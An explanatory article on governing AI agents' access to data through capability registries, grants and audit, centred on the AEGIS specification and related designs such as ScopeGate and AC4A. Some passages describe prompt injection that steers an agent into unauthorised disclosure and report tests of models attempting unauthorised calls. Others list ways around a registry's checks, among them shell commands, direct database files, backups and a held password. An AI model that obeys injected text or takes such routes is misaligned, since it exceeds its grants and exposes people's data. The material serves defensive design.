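# Governing AI agents' access to information with capability grants, revocation and audit

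## What does it mean to govern reading as a capability?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to run a query, open a file or send a message. Organisations that deploy agents often keep a capability registry, an authoritative list of the operations each agent may perform, and refuse any request that the list does not cover. It is natural to begin such a list with operations that change something, since a deleted file or a mistaken payment is soon noticed. One proposal would add reading to the list on the same terms. Database queries, file reads and API calls (requests to another program's published interface) would each need an explicit grant, carry a risk rating and leave an audit record, and an administrator could withdraw the grant.

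A company might have an agent that writes a monthly report on support tickets. The agent can query the ticket database, where each row holds a customer's name, the product, dates and the text of the complaint. It can also open contracts and invoices in the customer file store, and read and send internal mail. On the first of each month, it counts the tickets by product, looks into the background of the worst cases and mails a short report to the head of support.

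Suppose the registry lists only operations that change something, such as sending mail, editing a ticket, and writing or deleting a file. The agent may make forty tool calls, and only the last, which sends the report, is checked. Before that, it could pull every row of the ticket table when it needed a dozen totals, open the contract of a customer who had filed no ticket, or search the legal department's mail because one complaint mentioned a lawyer. The registry has no entries for these reads, so they are neither blocked nor recorded in the log of registry decisions. The final check covers only the recipient, and the head of support is an approved addressee, so the report is sent regardless of what it contains.

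The database and the file store have their own permissions, which may block some of the excess access. But these permissions attach to the account the agent logs in with, and an administrator who wants the report to work will be tempted to give that account access to the whole ticket table. The account would then have much wider rights than the report needs, and a registry without entries for reading would not narrow them.

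### The AEGIS proposal

*Article V — Information Sovereignty*, one of eleven articles in the AEGIS Initiative's charter, the *AEGIS Constitution* (2026), states that "Information access is a capability." Access must therefore meet four requirements that the charter already applies to actions. The agent needs an explicit grant, which is a record that gives one agent one capability over a stated set of resources. Someone must be able to trace the access to a verified and authorised actor, which the charter calls authority binding. The system must keep an audit record good enough to reconstruct what the agent accessed, under what authority and for what declared purpose. The system must also refuse any access without a grant, a rule known as default deny.

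The registry lists `data.database_query`, `data.api_call` and `filesystem.read` alongside entries such as `network.http_post`. They have the same kind of risk profile and the same revocation rules, although revoking a grant cannot take back data that an agent has already read.

The article is stricter than a list of readable systems. Permission to read a summary does not include permission to read the dataset behind it, and permission to query a system does not include permission to export its contents. The AEGIS Initiative gives the example of an agent that may query a telemetry database for aggregate figures but not for individual users' records, even if the database itself would allow it. The grant therefore still limits an agent whose account has more access than it needs. The report agent's login might open the whole ticket table, but the grant would restrict the agent to counts by product.

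The article leaves unclear whether an agent needs a capability to read its own company's data. The opening makes every access to information a capability, but the prohibition that follows covers reading, copying, transmitting or exposing information "across a trust boundary". Whether the report agent crosses such a boundary when it queries an internal database depends on where the company sets the boundary, which the article does not specify. The broader interpretation fits the rest of the text better, since the registry entries for reading make no exception for internal data. The article's claim about the size of the problem is also stronger than its evidence supports. It attributes most AI-related data exposure to missing governance rather than malice, but gives no figures and has a single footnote, to a paper from 1975.

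AEGIS (Architectural Enforcement and Governance of Intelligent Systems) is a specification published by a small initiative, not an adopted standard. The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0001* (2026), a "request for comments" and the first of its technical documents, dates from March 2026 and states that no AEGIS deployments existed when it was drafted. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Roadmap* (2026), from the same month, sets out five stages and places the project in the first, publishing the architecture; a working prototype belongs to the third. AEGIS Labs, a companion site, lists integrations under way with agent software from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a specified pattern for running agents offline. The project is separate from *The AEGIS Framework*, a guide to securing agents from the research firm Forrester. AEGIS states the idea plainly and in enough detail to show where it works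 and where it runs into difficulty.

### Access control before agents

Most of the parts are old. In 1971 Lampson, in *Protection*, described access control by means of a matrix. Each row belongs to a domain, which is whatever holds rights: a user, a program, or nowadays an agent. Each column belongs to an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet contains the rights that the domain has over the object, and Lampson's typical examples include "read" and "write". For the company with the ticket report, part of the matrix might look like this:

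| | Ticket database | Customer file store | Internal mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report agent | read | read | read, send |
| Support clerk | read, write | read | read, send |
| Billing program | none | read, write | send |

Lampson illustrates the procedure with a file read. When a domain *d* tries to read a file *n*, the program in charge of files looks up the cell *A*[*d*, *n*] and refuses unless the cell contains the "read" right.

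Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems seldom store all of it. They can store each column with its object as an access control list. The ticket database, for example, would hold the names of everyone who may use it, with their rights. Or they can store each row with its domain, which gives the report agent a set of capability tokens. Each token is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The list makes it easy to find out who can read the customer files, while the tokens make it easy to find out everything the report agent can read.

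*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out several principles that Article V applies to agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer suspects when someone misuses a right. In the paper's airline example, a human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may want to deny him a printout of the whole passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. The agent can change records that he cannot list, so reading is not simply a weaker form of writing.

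Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, and said that such systems must update the result when somebody's authority changes. They pictured a wall around each object, with a guard at its door. The guard is now called an enforcement point, the component that every request must pass through and that can block it.

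In AEGIS, the enforcement point consists of a gateway, which receives the agent's request, and a tool proxy, which carries out only what the decision allows. The sample request in the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS FAQ* (2026) is a read. An agent names itself, the capability `telemetry.query`, a resource (the authentication logs) and a search for more than ten failed logins, and software outside the model then decides whether the query runs. The AEGIS Initiative lists it as a guarantee that nothing reaches an external system except through the proxy, but it is more accurately a condition that the deployer has to meet. If the report agent also holds the database password, or can run code on a machine that does, it can reach the database without going through the proxy.

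Default deny descends from a principle that the same paper calls fail-safe defaults. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, and the person affected complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow illegitimate access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This argument is especially strong for reading, because an improper read of a customer's contract, unlike an improper write, leaves no altered data that someone might notice.

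### Three senses of "capability"

The word causes real confusion in this literature, because writers use it for three different things, sometimes within one document.

In AEGIS, a capability is a named permission in a registry. Tannenbaum's *AEGIS Capability Model* (2026) defines it as "a typed permission for a specific action domain", written as a domain and an operation, as in `filesystem.read`. Knowing the name does not give an agent access. The gateway must find a current grant for that agent, operation and resource, and under the AEGIS Initiative's *Article I — Bounded Capability*, it immediately refuses any request without one.

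The older, computer-security sense of "capability" dates from 1966. According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in a design for an operating system in which each running process pointed to a list of capabilities. Each item on the list named an object and specified the rights to it; for a segment of memory, these could be read, read and write, or several combinations with execution. Such an item is a capability token, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an "unforgeable ticket" that a program presents as proof of its right. In a recent version, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose signed tokens that state which agent may use which service, within what limits and until when (*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*). The receiving service can verify a token without asking a central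 registry. They think this suits large numbers of short-lived agents better than access control lists do, but acknowledge that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks tokens entirely offline.

AEGIS uses the vocabulary of tokens but keeps its grants in a central registry, which the gateway consults at every request. This registry is close to the global table of domains, objects and rights that Lampson considered as the simplest way to store his access matrix. He thought such a table usually impractical, mainly for reasons of memory and storage that matter less today. Results about token systems therefore do not automatically apply to AEGIS. Registry entries cannot leak as tokens can, but the gateway may be unable to reach the registry when it has to decide on a request, whereas an agent that holds a token could still use it.

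In the third sense, which comes from AI research, a capability is something a model is able to do. Subramanian and Sengupta write of "high capability language models" in the abstract of their paper on capability tokens. The AEGIS Initiative's *Preamble* describes modern systems as "optimized for capability", and the first article after it uses the same word for a permission. "Ability" is a safer term for this third sense. The report agent may well have the ability to write a query that joins every customer to every complaint, but the registry determines whether it has the capability, however skilful the model is.

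### What agents change

Requiring permission to read is not new. Lampson counted reading or copying another user's data without permission among the harms that protection exists to prevent, and Saltzer and Schroeder put the unauthorised release of information first in their list of violations. Practice lagged behind design, and Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that many of the most widely used commercial batch systems could not stop a determined user from reading everything on the machine. But operating systems with access control have treated reading as an access right from the beginning. Article V sets out to repair an omission that arises when designers of agent systems build a new layer of control above the operating system that covers actions but not reads.

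Conditions on access are not new either. The AEGIS Initiative contrasts its approach with traditional access control, which it describes as static and checking only whether a user has permission. But Saltzer and Schroeder had already discussed an owner who wants to allow access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, or only if the reader sees no more than an average of the data. The way agents behave is a better reason to give reading fresh attention.

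A conventional reporting program reads what its programmer told it to read, while an agent receives a goal and chooses what to read as it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the problem this creates for least privilege with an assistant whose task resembles the ticket report. The assistant could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans produce an adequate report, and the second may need every permission it includes. A reviewer who sees only the second plan and asks whether the agent needs each permission will therefore approve them all, giving the agent far more access than the task requires.

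They therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Let *g* be the goal and Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) the set of plans that reach it with at least quality *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires, and *G* the permissions that the current grant makes available. The system should look for

π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*,

that is, a good enough plan that needs nothing beyond the grant. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. A registry with default deny can enforce the boundary *G*, but somebody still has to set it. An administrator who has seen only the greedy plan will write a greedy grant, and the registry will then enforce it faithfully.

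Agents also combine what they read. The report agent can put a name from the ticket table next to a price from a contract and a remark from an internal mail, producing a paragraph that none of the three sources contained. The AEGIS Initiative cites this recombination as a reason to govern reads at all. Recombination is also a problem for the Initiative's own method, because a registry that grants access to each source separately can approve all three reads without anyone having considered the combined result. Zhou and Zhang make the related point that permission to read a document in a workflow need not include permission to send it to a processing service, another agent or an outside recipient, so each of these steps needs its own decision.

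Finally, what an agent reads can affect what it does next. Zhou and Zhang contrast language-model agents with conventional software, which separates control logic from untrusted data. A language-model agent chooses its next step from a context that contains both instructions and retrieved text. In their example, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the recipient the user's grant permits, while a retrieved document asks the agent to copy the report to Bob as well. The directory supplies evidence for a choice the user has already authorised, whereas the document proposes a new disclosure. The document's presence in the agent's context does not authorise that disclosure, but the agent may still act on the request.

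Customers write the complaints in the ticket database, so permission to read it determines both what the agent could disclose and who gets a chance to influence the agent. A registry that rates reads only by the sensitivity of the data would not account for this influence, because a ticket from an unknown customer may contain nothing confidential and still affect what the agent does.

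## What does a registry entry contain, and how is a request decided?

Besides the grants, a capability registry holds an entry for each operation, which defines it and sets outer limits on its use by any agent. The model entry in the AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0003* (2026) is a read, `telemetry.query`. It covers searches of security telemetry, the records that an organisation's systems keep of logins, network traffic and similar events. Its main fields are these:

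| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `parent` | `telemetry.*` | Places the entry in a family whose limits it inherits |
| `allowed_roles` | security analyst, incident responder | Restricts who is eligible |
| `environments` | staging, production | Restricts the systems on which an agent may use it |
| `risk_level` | low | Rates the capability on a scale from low to critical |
| `max_results` | 500 | Caps the results of a query |
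| `timeout_ms` | 10,000 | Stops a query after ten seconds |

The entry also has a description, a version number and a flag that shows whether the capability is being phased out. RFC-0003 leaves open whether a request for a flagged capability should be refused automatically or sent to a human.

The two numerical limits restrict the size of a query, not its content. A search that returns 400 routine firewall events and one that returns an employee's logins for the past year both stay within them. No field marks a table, a column or a person's records as off limits, so any such restriction has to come from the grant or a policy rule.

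RFC-0003 requires the registry to reject a badly formed entry at registration. An entry's name must follow a set pattern, its parent must exist, and its roles and constraints must be ones the system knows. Under a strict reading, the sample entry fails these checks. The pattern permits lower-case letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, but the parent's name, `telemetry.*`, contains an asterisk. A strict registry would reject the parent, and then reject `telemetry.query` because its parent doesn't exist. The error is easy to fix, but the Initiative froze the document as final in March 2026, and an implementer who follows it exactly will run into the problem at the first entry.

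The AEGIS Initiative's charter also requires the registry to be version-controlled and cryptographically signed, and every change to it to be explicitly authorised. These controls matter because anyone who can edit an entry can affect many agents. For example, raising `max_results` from 500 to 50,000 would widen every grant that relies on the entry's limit.

### What a grant adds

The fullest description of a grant is in the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AIAM-1* (2026), a draft on identity and access management for agents. Each grant must have an identifier and must name the capability, the grantee, the scope, the issuer, and the times of issue and expiry. Constraints, such as a limit on the number of queries, are recommended but optional. For the report agent, a grant might look like this:

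| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | `data.database_query` |
| Grantee | the report agent |
| Scope | the ticket table, previous month |
| Issuer | the head of support |
| Issued and expires | 1 October, 06:00 to 12:00 |
| Constraints | counts by product only; at most 50 rows per query |

Without the optional constraints line, the grant would still be valid, but the agent could read every complaint from the month, including names. An organisation that wants to limit reads would benefit from making constraints compulsory for them.

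AIAM-1 treats an expired grant as nonexistent and requires that an administrator be able to revoke one grant without shutting down the agent or cancelling its identity. The draft is nearly right that grants under the earlier AEGIS documents last until someone revokes them. Tannenbaum requires an expiry date on temporary grants, but does not require grants to be temporary. An expiry date achieves little if it is too far away, and the draft gives ten years as an example of a term that defeats the purpose.

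BIAN's *Issue capability token*, part of a separate project with a similar name, Agent Governance Protocol, uses much the same fields. A token request includes the agent, the issuer, the permitted actions, constraints and an expiry time. It also includes a principal, a party, other than the agent, to whom the permission relates.

### One read request from start to finish

In the earlier example, an agent searches the authentication logs for failed logins. Its software sends the gateway a proposal in the format of AGP-1, the AEGIS protocol. The proposal carries a request number, a timestamp, the agent's identity and its means of authentication, as set out in the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Message Schemas & Field Specifications* (2026). The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Governance Engine Specification* also requires the capability, the resource and some context, and a request that lacks any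 of these is refused. Reads, deletions and all other requests go through the same checks in the same order.

The gateway now looks up the capability, following the procedure in the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Policy Evaluation & Capability Resolution* (2026). If the registry has no entry for `telemetry.query`, the request ends there. If it has one, the gateway combines the entry's rules and limits with those of its parent. AGP-1 and RFC-0003 give different entries under this name. AGP-1's version allows 1,000 results instead of 500, has a different parent, lists managers instead of incident responders, and gives the risk as 2.5 instead of "low". Both entries are illustrations, so neither is wrong.

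The gateway next checks for a grant. It refuses the request if it finds none for this agent and capability, or if an administrator has revoked or suspended the grant. The published lookup uses only the agent's identity and the capability's name, so this step never compares the requested resource with the grant's scope, although the AEGIS Initiative's charter also requires a grant for the exact resource. An agent with a grant for the authentication logs would therefore pass this check when requesting the payroll system's logs, and only a policy rule could stop the query later. The omission is more serious for reading than for most other operations, because a read grant mainly has to settle which data the agent may see.

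The gateway then checks the policy rules, each of which pairs conditions with an outcome. One example in AGP-1 lets analysts and managers run queries during working hours on weekdays. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses the request. An agent therefore needs both a grant and a rule that permits that use of the grant.

An approval comes with limits. In AGP-1's sample decision, these are 500 results, fifteen seconds, encryption and a detailed log. The protocol makes the client, which sent the proposal, responsible for keeping to them. Tannenbaum assigns enforcement to the tool proxy instead, which is safer for reads. If the database returns 5,000 rows and the agent's software has to discard 4,500 of them, the excess data has already reached the agent's side.

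Besides plain approval and refusal, a request can be escalated, which holds it until a second authority approves it. RFC-0003 also has an outcome called "require confirmation". For this outcome, the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Complete Specification Suite & Index* requires the user to consent and the client to resubmit the request. Tannenbaum's list has "constrain" in place of "require confirmation", meaning approval with limits. An implementer has to decide whether to treat these as four outcomes or five.

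The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0006* specifies a smaller version of this design, a plug-in for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that uses a single local file as the registry. The file sorts classes of action into permitted, escalated and denied, and the plug-in intercepts every tool call before it runs. If the file is missing, the plug-in refuses every call. The specification sets Claude Code's own permissions to permissive so that AEGIS alone decides, so Claude Code would do little to block any call the plug-in failed to intercept.

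### Where two AEGIS documents disagree

In AGP-1's sample rules, the working-hours rule allows a query and has priority 100. Another rule, with priority 50, escalates a query to a human if its complexity score is above 5 and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. If an agent in the analyst role with a trust score of 0.6 submits a query of complexity 8 at 10 a.m. on a Monday, both rules match and no deny rule does.

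Under RFC-0003, the gateway sorts all the rules by priority number, from 0, the highest priority, upward. It therefore reaches the escalate rule at 50 before the allow rule at 100. A matching deny rule anywhere in the list would override both, but there is none, so the first match, the escalate rule, applies and the query waits for a human. A step called "risk overrides" could still change this result, but the document does not define it.

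Under AGP-1, a larger number means a higher priority. The gateway also groups the rules by outcome, trying all the deny rules first, then all the allow rules, then the escalate rules. The working-hours rule is an allow rule and it matches, so the function returns "allow" and the query runs without the gateway ever evaluating the escalate rule.

Even if an administrator raised the escalate rule to priority 1,000 to correct for the opposite meanings of the numbers, AGP-1 would still allow the query, because it considers every allow rule before any escalate rule. The administrator would have to write the exception into the allow rule or turn the escalation into a denial. The sample rule's description is "Escalate complex queries for review", but during working hours the rule would not do that for any analyst. Putting allow rules first is defensible if escalation is meant as a gentler form of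 refusal, for requests that no rule allows.

There is a third possible answer. The AGP-1 entry for `telemetry.query` sets a maximum query complexity of 5, which a query of complexity 8 exceeds. The evaluation function does not check this limit. If another component enforced it, the query would fail outright, and the escalate rule would never have a complex query to escalate.

Inheritance produces a similar conflict. Suppose that a parent entry caps results at 500 and somebody registers a child entry with a cap of 5,000. RFC-0003 lets a child override its parent's constraints but resolves conflicts in favour of the stricter one, so the cap stays at 500. A comment in AGP-1 gives the opposite rule, that the child's value overrides the parent's, which makes the cap 5,000. The code above that comment may do something else again. It copies each entry's constraints into one list, with later values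 replacing earlier ones, and an earlier step in the same document puts the child first and the parent last. In that order, the parent always wins. A child entry that tries to tighten the cap to 50 brings out the difference:

| Rule | Parent 500, child 5,000 | Parent 500, child 50 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC-0003: stricter value wins | 500 | 50 |
| AGP-1, comment: child wins | 5,000 | 50 |
| AGP-1, code in the listed order: parent wins | 500 | 500 |

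Only the stricter-value rule is safe in both columns. Under the rule in the comment, the author of a child entry can escape a limit set for the whole family, while the code silently discards a deliberate restriction.

Both documents describe policy evaluation as deterministic, and each published procedure largely is, since the same input produces the same decision. But two deterministic procedures can consistently give different decisions for the same request. RFC-0003 sets as a criterion of success that the same request, policy set and registry always produce the same decision. In the Monday query all three are the same, but the decision still depends on which document the programmer followed. AGP-1 also guarantees that exactly one policy matches each request, yet it gives four rules for cases in which several match.

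To let an investigator replay the decision behind a past read, RFC-0003 requires the version of the policy set and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the rules. These identify the text of the rules but not the order in which the software applied them. An investigator whose evaluator applies the rules in a different order could confirm that the hash matches and still conclude that a human should have reviewed the query. The record would therefore also need the version of the evaluator.

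Shared test cases would expose such conflicts early. AGP-1 recommends tests for each policy and a simulation that runs past requests against new rules. In its made-up example, 23 of 10,000 decisions change from allow to deny. The same simulation could compare two evaluators on one set of rules. The AEGIS Initiative's first technical document left open whether to define a formal conformance test suite. There were no deployments at that time, so practical use could not have revealed the contradictions.

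### Registries that describe and records that permit

Other designs separate the description of an operation more sharply from the permission to use it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a layer of software above Linux or Windows that would manage agents much as an operating system manages programs. Its registry lists tools, and each tool's definition includes the form of the input, the side effects, the capabilities an agent must hold, rate limits, the expected output and the audit requirements. Agents may discover new tools while they run, so a privileged mechanism has to admit and classify each tool before any agent uses it. An agent's permission to use a tool is separate from the definition and has its own limits on resources, argument values and times.

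In a second paper, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) use "capability" to mean a description of a service, which they compare to a service interface and distinguish from a security token. The service's provider or a registry curator writes the description, which covers inputs, outputs, side effects, region, cost and compliance. A provider has an interest in making the description attractive, so Sharma and Shah warn that "A capability advertisement is not a trust guarantee" and have the control software check its signature, origin and freshness before use.

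That software chooses among providers in two stages. Let *i* be the task with its constraints, *P* the set of providers and *S*<sub>t</sub> the current state of the system. Each function *h*<sub>j</sub> equals 1 if a provider *p* meets a particular hard constraint and 0 if it does not. The eligible providers are

*F*(*i*, *S*<sub>t</sub>) = { *p* ∈ *P* : ∏<sub>j</sub> *h*<sub>j</sub>(*i*, *p*, *S*<sub>t</sub>) = 1 }.

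A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so no advantage in quality or price can make up for a failed constraint. In the paper's hypothetical example, the provider with the best fit (0.94) drops out because the data must stay in a region where that provider does not operate. The software ranks the others only after this exclusion.

An eligible provider still needs authority, which comes from a separate record called the delegation context. This record resembles an AEGIS grant. In the Sharma and Shah example, it lets a summary agent read one customer case and write a summary for five minutes, and forbids the agent to modify the case or use the external network. The records are separate because a provider can truthfully describe what a service does, but only someone with authority over the data can decide who may use the service on it.

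Both papers give weaker guarantees for reading than AEGIS does. The first paper's design sends all tool calls through the same checks, but the paper states default deny as a principle for tools with side effects, and its central guarantee covers only actions with side effects. Its list of side effects includes file writes and network calls but not file reads. Its lowest autonomy level is "read only", which it equates with having no side effects.

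The second paper requires valid authority and a policy decision for every "consequential" action. Whether an action is consequential depends largely on the side effects listed in the service's description. The paper's sample service reads a confidential customer case but declares no side effects. The definition also mentions "other irreversible impact", which could include disclosure, but a system that trusts the declaration would not treat the read as consequential. Sharma and Shah recommend, as a matter of design, a deterministic check on access to protected data, and they concede that systems with high security needs should not rely on declarations alone. They report no large-scale test of the architecture.

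### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

A complete registry can still leave an important decision to the model. Suppose it exposes a tool called `open_contract` to the report agent, which must supply a contract number with each call. Exposing the tool means that the agent may open contracts, but the software must still authorise each call by checking whether the agent may open that particular contract, such as 4471, for the current task at that time. If the software checks only that the tool exists and the argument is a valid number, it leaves that decision to the model.

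*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three widely used pieces of agent software: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none had a default check that compared the argument values in a model's proposed call with a fixed policy and refused the call if they violated it.

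LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the input, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these are not a mandatory veto, and developers have to add human approval themselves. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on an access key with restricted rights, but within those limits it forwards the amount, the customer and other details as the model supplied them.

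Mellafe Zuvic calls these design choices, not security flaws, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the developers who use them. The danger is an old one called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion test of 27 models, text from outsiders led the twelve cheaper models to attempt an unauthorised call in 60.3 per cent of cases on average, against 18.9 per cent for the fifteen flagship models. These were attempts in a closed test environment, and some flagship models did much worse than the average.

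The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, stands between the model and its tools and applies five checks in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as a payout account, must have an approved value.
3. An amount of money must be a genuine number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where a repeated action would do harm, the request must come with a trusted key that identifies it, so that the same payment does not go out twice.
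5. Anything that has not passed every check is refused, including a request that causes an error.

The model must not be able to influence the policy. If it could add an account to the approved list, a text that misled it about the payment could also mislead it about the list.

Using a simulated merchant system, Mellafe Zuvic sent the same unauthorised payout through LangChain's default route and through ScopeGate. LangChain's route executed it and ScopeGate refused it. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to bypass it. In a further run, a model made 40 attempts and could adapt to the reasons for each refusal, but none of its 29 unauthorised calls got through. Ten harmless calls all passed.

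The result on the prepared set is not fully independent, because that set had earlier exposed a fault in a ScopeGate prototype, which Mellafe Zuvic then fixed. There were also only ten harmless calls, so even if they were a random sample of normal work, the result would be consistent with a true rate of wrongful refusals as high as one in four. One person wrote the audit, the control and most of the tests, and the findings apply to particular versions of the source code, which later releases may have changed. The comparison between the two routes is the firmest result, because it follows directly from how the software works and anyone can repeat it with the published code.

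### What the same check would need for reads

The audit concentrated on tools that change something. ScopeGate suits these tools because a payment's arguments, including the account and the amount, reveal most of its effect. A gate could similarly check a request to open one contract by comparing the contract's number with a list. A database query is harder to check because it may reach a table directly, through a saved view or by joining it to another table. The gate must first determine which data the call will touch, a step called resource mapping.

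Somebody also has to produce the list of permitted values. Mellafe Zuvic requires a policy that does not depend on the model's output and does not change during a conversation. This is easy for payout accounts, which rarely change. But the report agent can identify the relevant contracts only after reading the complaints. As a compromise, ordinary software could run a fixed query before the agent starts, listing the customers who filed tickets that month. The gate would then permit only those customers' contracts. The list would be longer than necessary, since most of the tickets are trivial, but nothing a customer wrote in a complaint could add somebody else's contract to it.

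The limit on money would become a limit on rows or, better, on the number of people whose records the agent has seen. It would have to apply to the total across calls, because an agent capped at 500 results per query can still collect 5,000 rows in ten queries. The key that prevents repetition has no close equivalent, because reading the same unchanged rows twice discloses nothing new.

The gate cannot judge some reads from the call alone. A search of the company's mail for the word "lawyer" may return three messages or three thousand, from any department, so the gate would have to examine the results before the agent receives them. Sharma and Shah include checks on a tool's output, but their filters for sensitive data run just before the data leaves for an external destination, by which time the agent may already have read it. Refusals can also leak information. If the gate returns "not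 permitted" for contract 4471 and "not found" for contract 4472, the agent learns that contract 4471 exists.

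## How does a system know which data a call will reach?

A registry of actions is a list of verbs, such as delete, pay, send and read. An administrator can roughly judge the possible harm from "delete" or "pay", but can tell almost nothing from "read". An agent with `filesystem.read` makes the same kind of call to open the canteen menu and the payroll file, so the risk depends entirely on which file it opens. A registry that governs reading therefore needs resource mapping, which means working out which data each call will reach. This is often hard because calls correspond only loosely to data.

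The same record usually exists in several places. The report agent might be able to reach the text of contract 4471 in four ways:

| Where the text is | What the agent does | Likely registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file store | opens the document | `filesystem.read` |
| Customer-records service | requests the contract by number | `data.api_call` |
| Company search index | searches for the customer's name | `data.api_call` or `data.database_query` |
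| Nightly backup | opens the archive | `filesystem.read` |

If an administrator removes the document from the agent's scope in the file store, the other three routes still work. The entries also overlap, so an agent that lacks one capability can often get the same data with another, and the least restrictive entry determines what it can reach. For example, the widely used database program SQLite keeps a whole database in one ordinary file, so an agent that may open the file can read every table without `data.database_query`. Similarly, many APIs do little more than run a database query and return the rows.

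A single shell command, which is a line of text that tells the operating system what to run, can print a file, query a database and download data from an API, which covers all three entries. A registry entry for running shell commands therefore grants every read that the agent's account can perform.

The method of a web request does not reliably show whether the request reads or changes data. By convention, GET retrieves something and POST submits something. But the protocol does not prevent a server from changing data in response to a GET, and many services accept reads by POST because a long query does not fit comfortably in a web address. One example comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside tools and data. A post on the protocol's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample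 search for "otters" sent as a POST. A rule that let a read-only agent send only GET requests would block this search.

Row limits have a different weakness. The AEGIS entry for `telemetry.query` caps results at 500 rows, but it doesn't limit how many rows the database examines to produce them. If the report agent asks which customer received the largest refund, the database returns a single row, but that row depends on every refund in the table and reveals that nobody else received more. A total can also draw on every record without returning any of them.

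Even an exact file name may not show which file a call will reach, because on most operating systems the name can be a link to a file stored elsewhere. A check on the name could then approve one file while the program opens another. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that finds the actual object behind a name before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

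### AC4A: permissions on resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), short for "access control for agents", attaches permissions to data instead of to calls. Each permission pairs a set of resources with an action on them.

Applications arrange their resources in trees. A calendar's tree might run from year to month to day, and a permission for a parent covers everything below it. The set `Year(2026)::Month(October)` contains all of that month's entries, and `Year(?)::Month(January)`, where `?` is a wildcard, contains the entries for every January. One application can have several trees for the same data. A calendar can also divide its entries by time interval, and a payment wallet can list a card's transactions by month or as the five most recent. AC4A does not check that the values are valid, but a grant for a month that does not exist would do no harm because no call would need it.

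Each application also defines its actions, usually read, write and create. "Read" covers anything that makes data visible to the agent without changing it, including searching and listing.

When an agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and runs two functions that the application has supplied. The permission function translates the call into the permissions it needs. The second function, `resource_difference`, takes one needed set and one granted set and returns what the grant leaves uncovered:

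`resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining`

AC4A applies it to one grant after another, each time passing on only the part of the request that the grants so far have not covered. Suppose the ticket system divides its tickets by date interval and the agent asks for all of October's tickets. The administrator has granted read access for 1–15 and 16–30 October, leaving out 31 October by mistake.

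| Grant considered | Still missing afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | 1–31 October |
| 1–15 October | 16–31 October |
| 16–30 October | 31 October |

No grants are left to check, and one day is still not covered, so AC4A refuses the whole call. It does not return the thirty days that the agent may read, although the agent could request those in a new call. The administrator's dashboard shows the uncovered day, which makes the mistake easy to find. AC4A repeats the procedure for each action that a call needs, so permission to write October's tickets would not let an agent read them.

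The procedure is safe only if `resource_difference` never drops something that the grant fails to cover. In symbols, the function must satisfy

*Need* ∖ *Have* ⊆ *Remaining*.

A day that appears in no grant then remains after every subtraction, and the call fails. Sharma and Grossman instead require that the function never return anything outside the original need. That is not enough, because a function that always returned an empty set would meet this condition and approve every request. They also say the algorithm stays sound if a function rounds coverage up, but in the October example, rounding the second grant up to the end of the month would remove the 31st from the remainder and let the agent read a day that nobody had granted. Developers who write their own version should use the stricter condition.

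A function that returns too much is safe but inconvenient. AC4A comes with helper functions for simple cases, such as a request for one month when the grant covers the year. They do not combine smaller grants, so an agent with 31 separate permissions for the days of October could still be denied the whole month. A cautious function's result can also depend on the order of the grants. For example, a function might be able to trim a request only from its start, and an agent with grants for 1–15 and 16–31 October might request the whole month. If AC4A considers the earlier grant first, nothing remains after the second and the call succeeds. If it considers the later grant first, the function cannot use that grant, so the second half of the month remains uncovered and the call fails. Sharma and Grossman leave it to developers to avoid such functions.

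### What the application has to get right

AC4A cannot check whether the permission function describes a call correctly. If a call reads a calendar from 1 January to 15 February, the function can safely return those 46 days or round up and require all of January and February. If it returns only January, AC4A will check only for permission to read January and let the agent read two weeks of February as well. For calls that nobody has mapped, Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring very broad permissions, to prevent most agents from making those calls.

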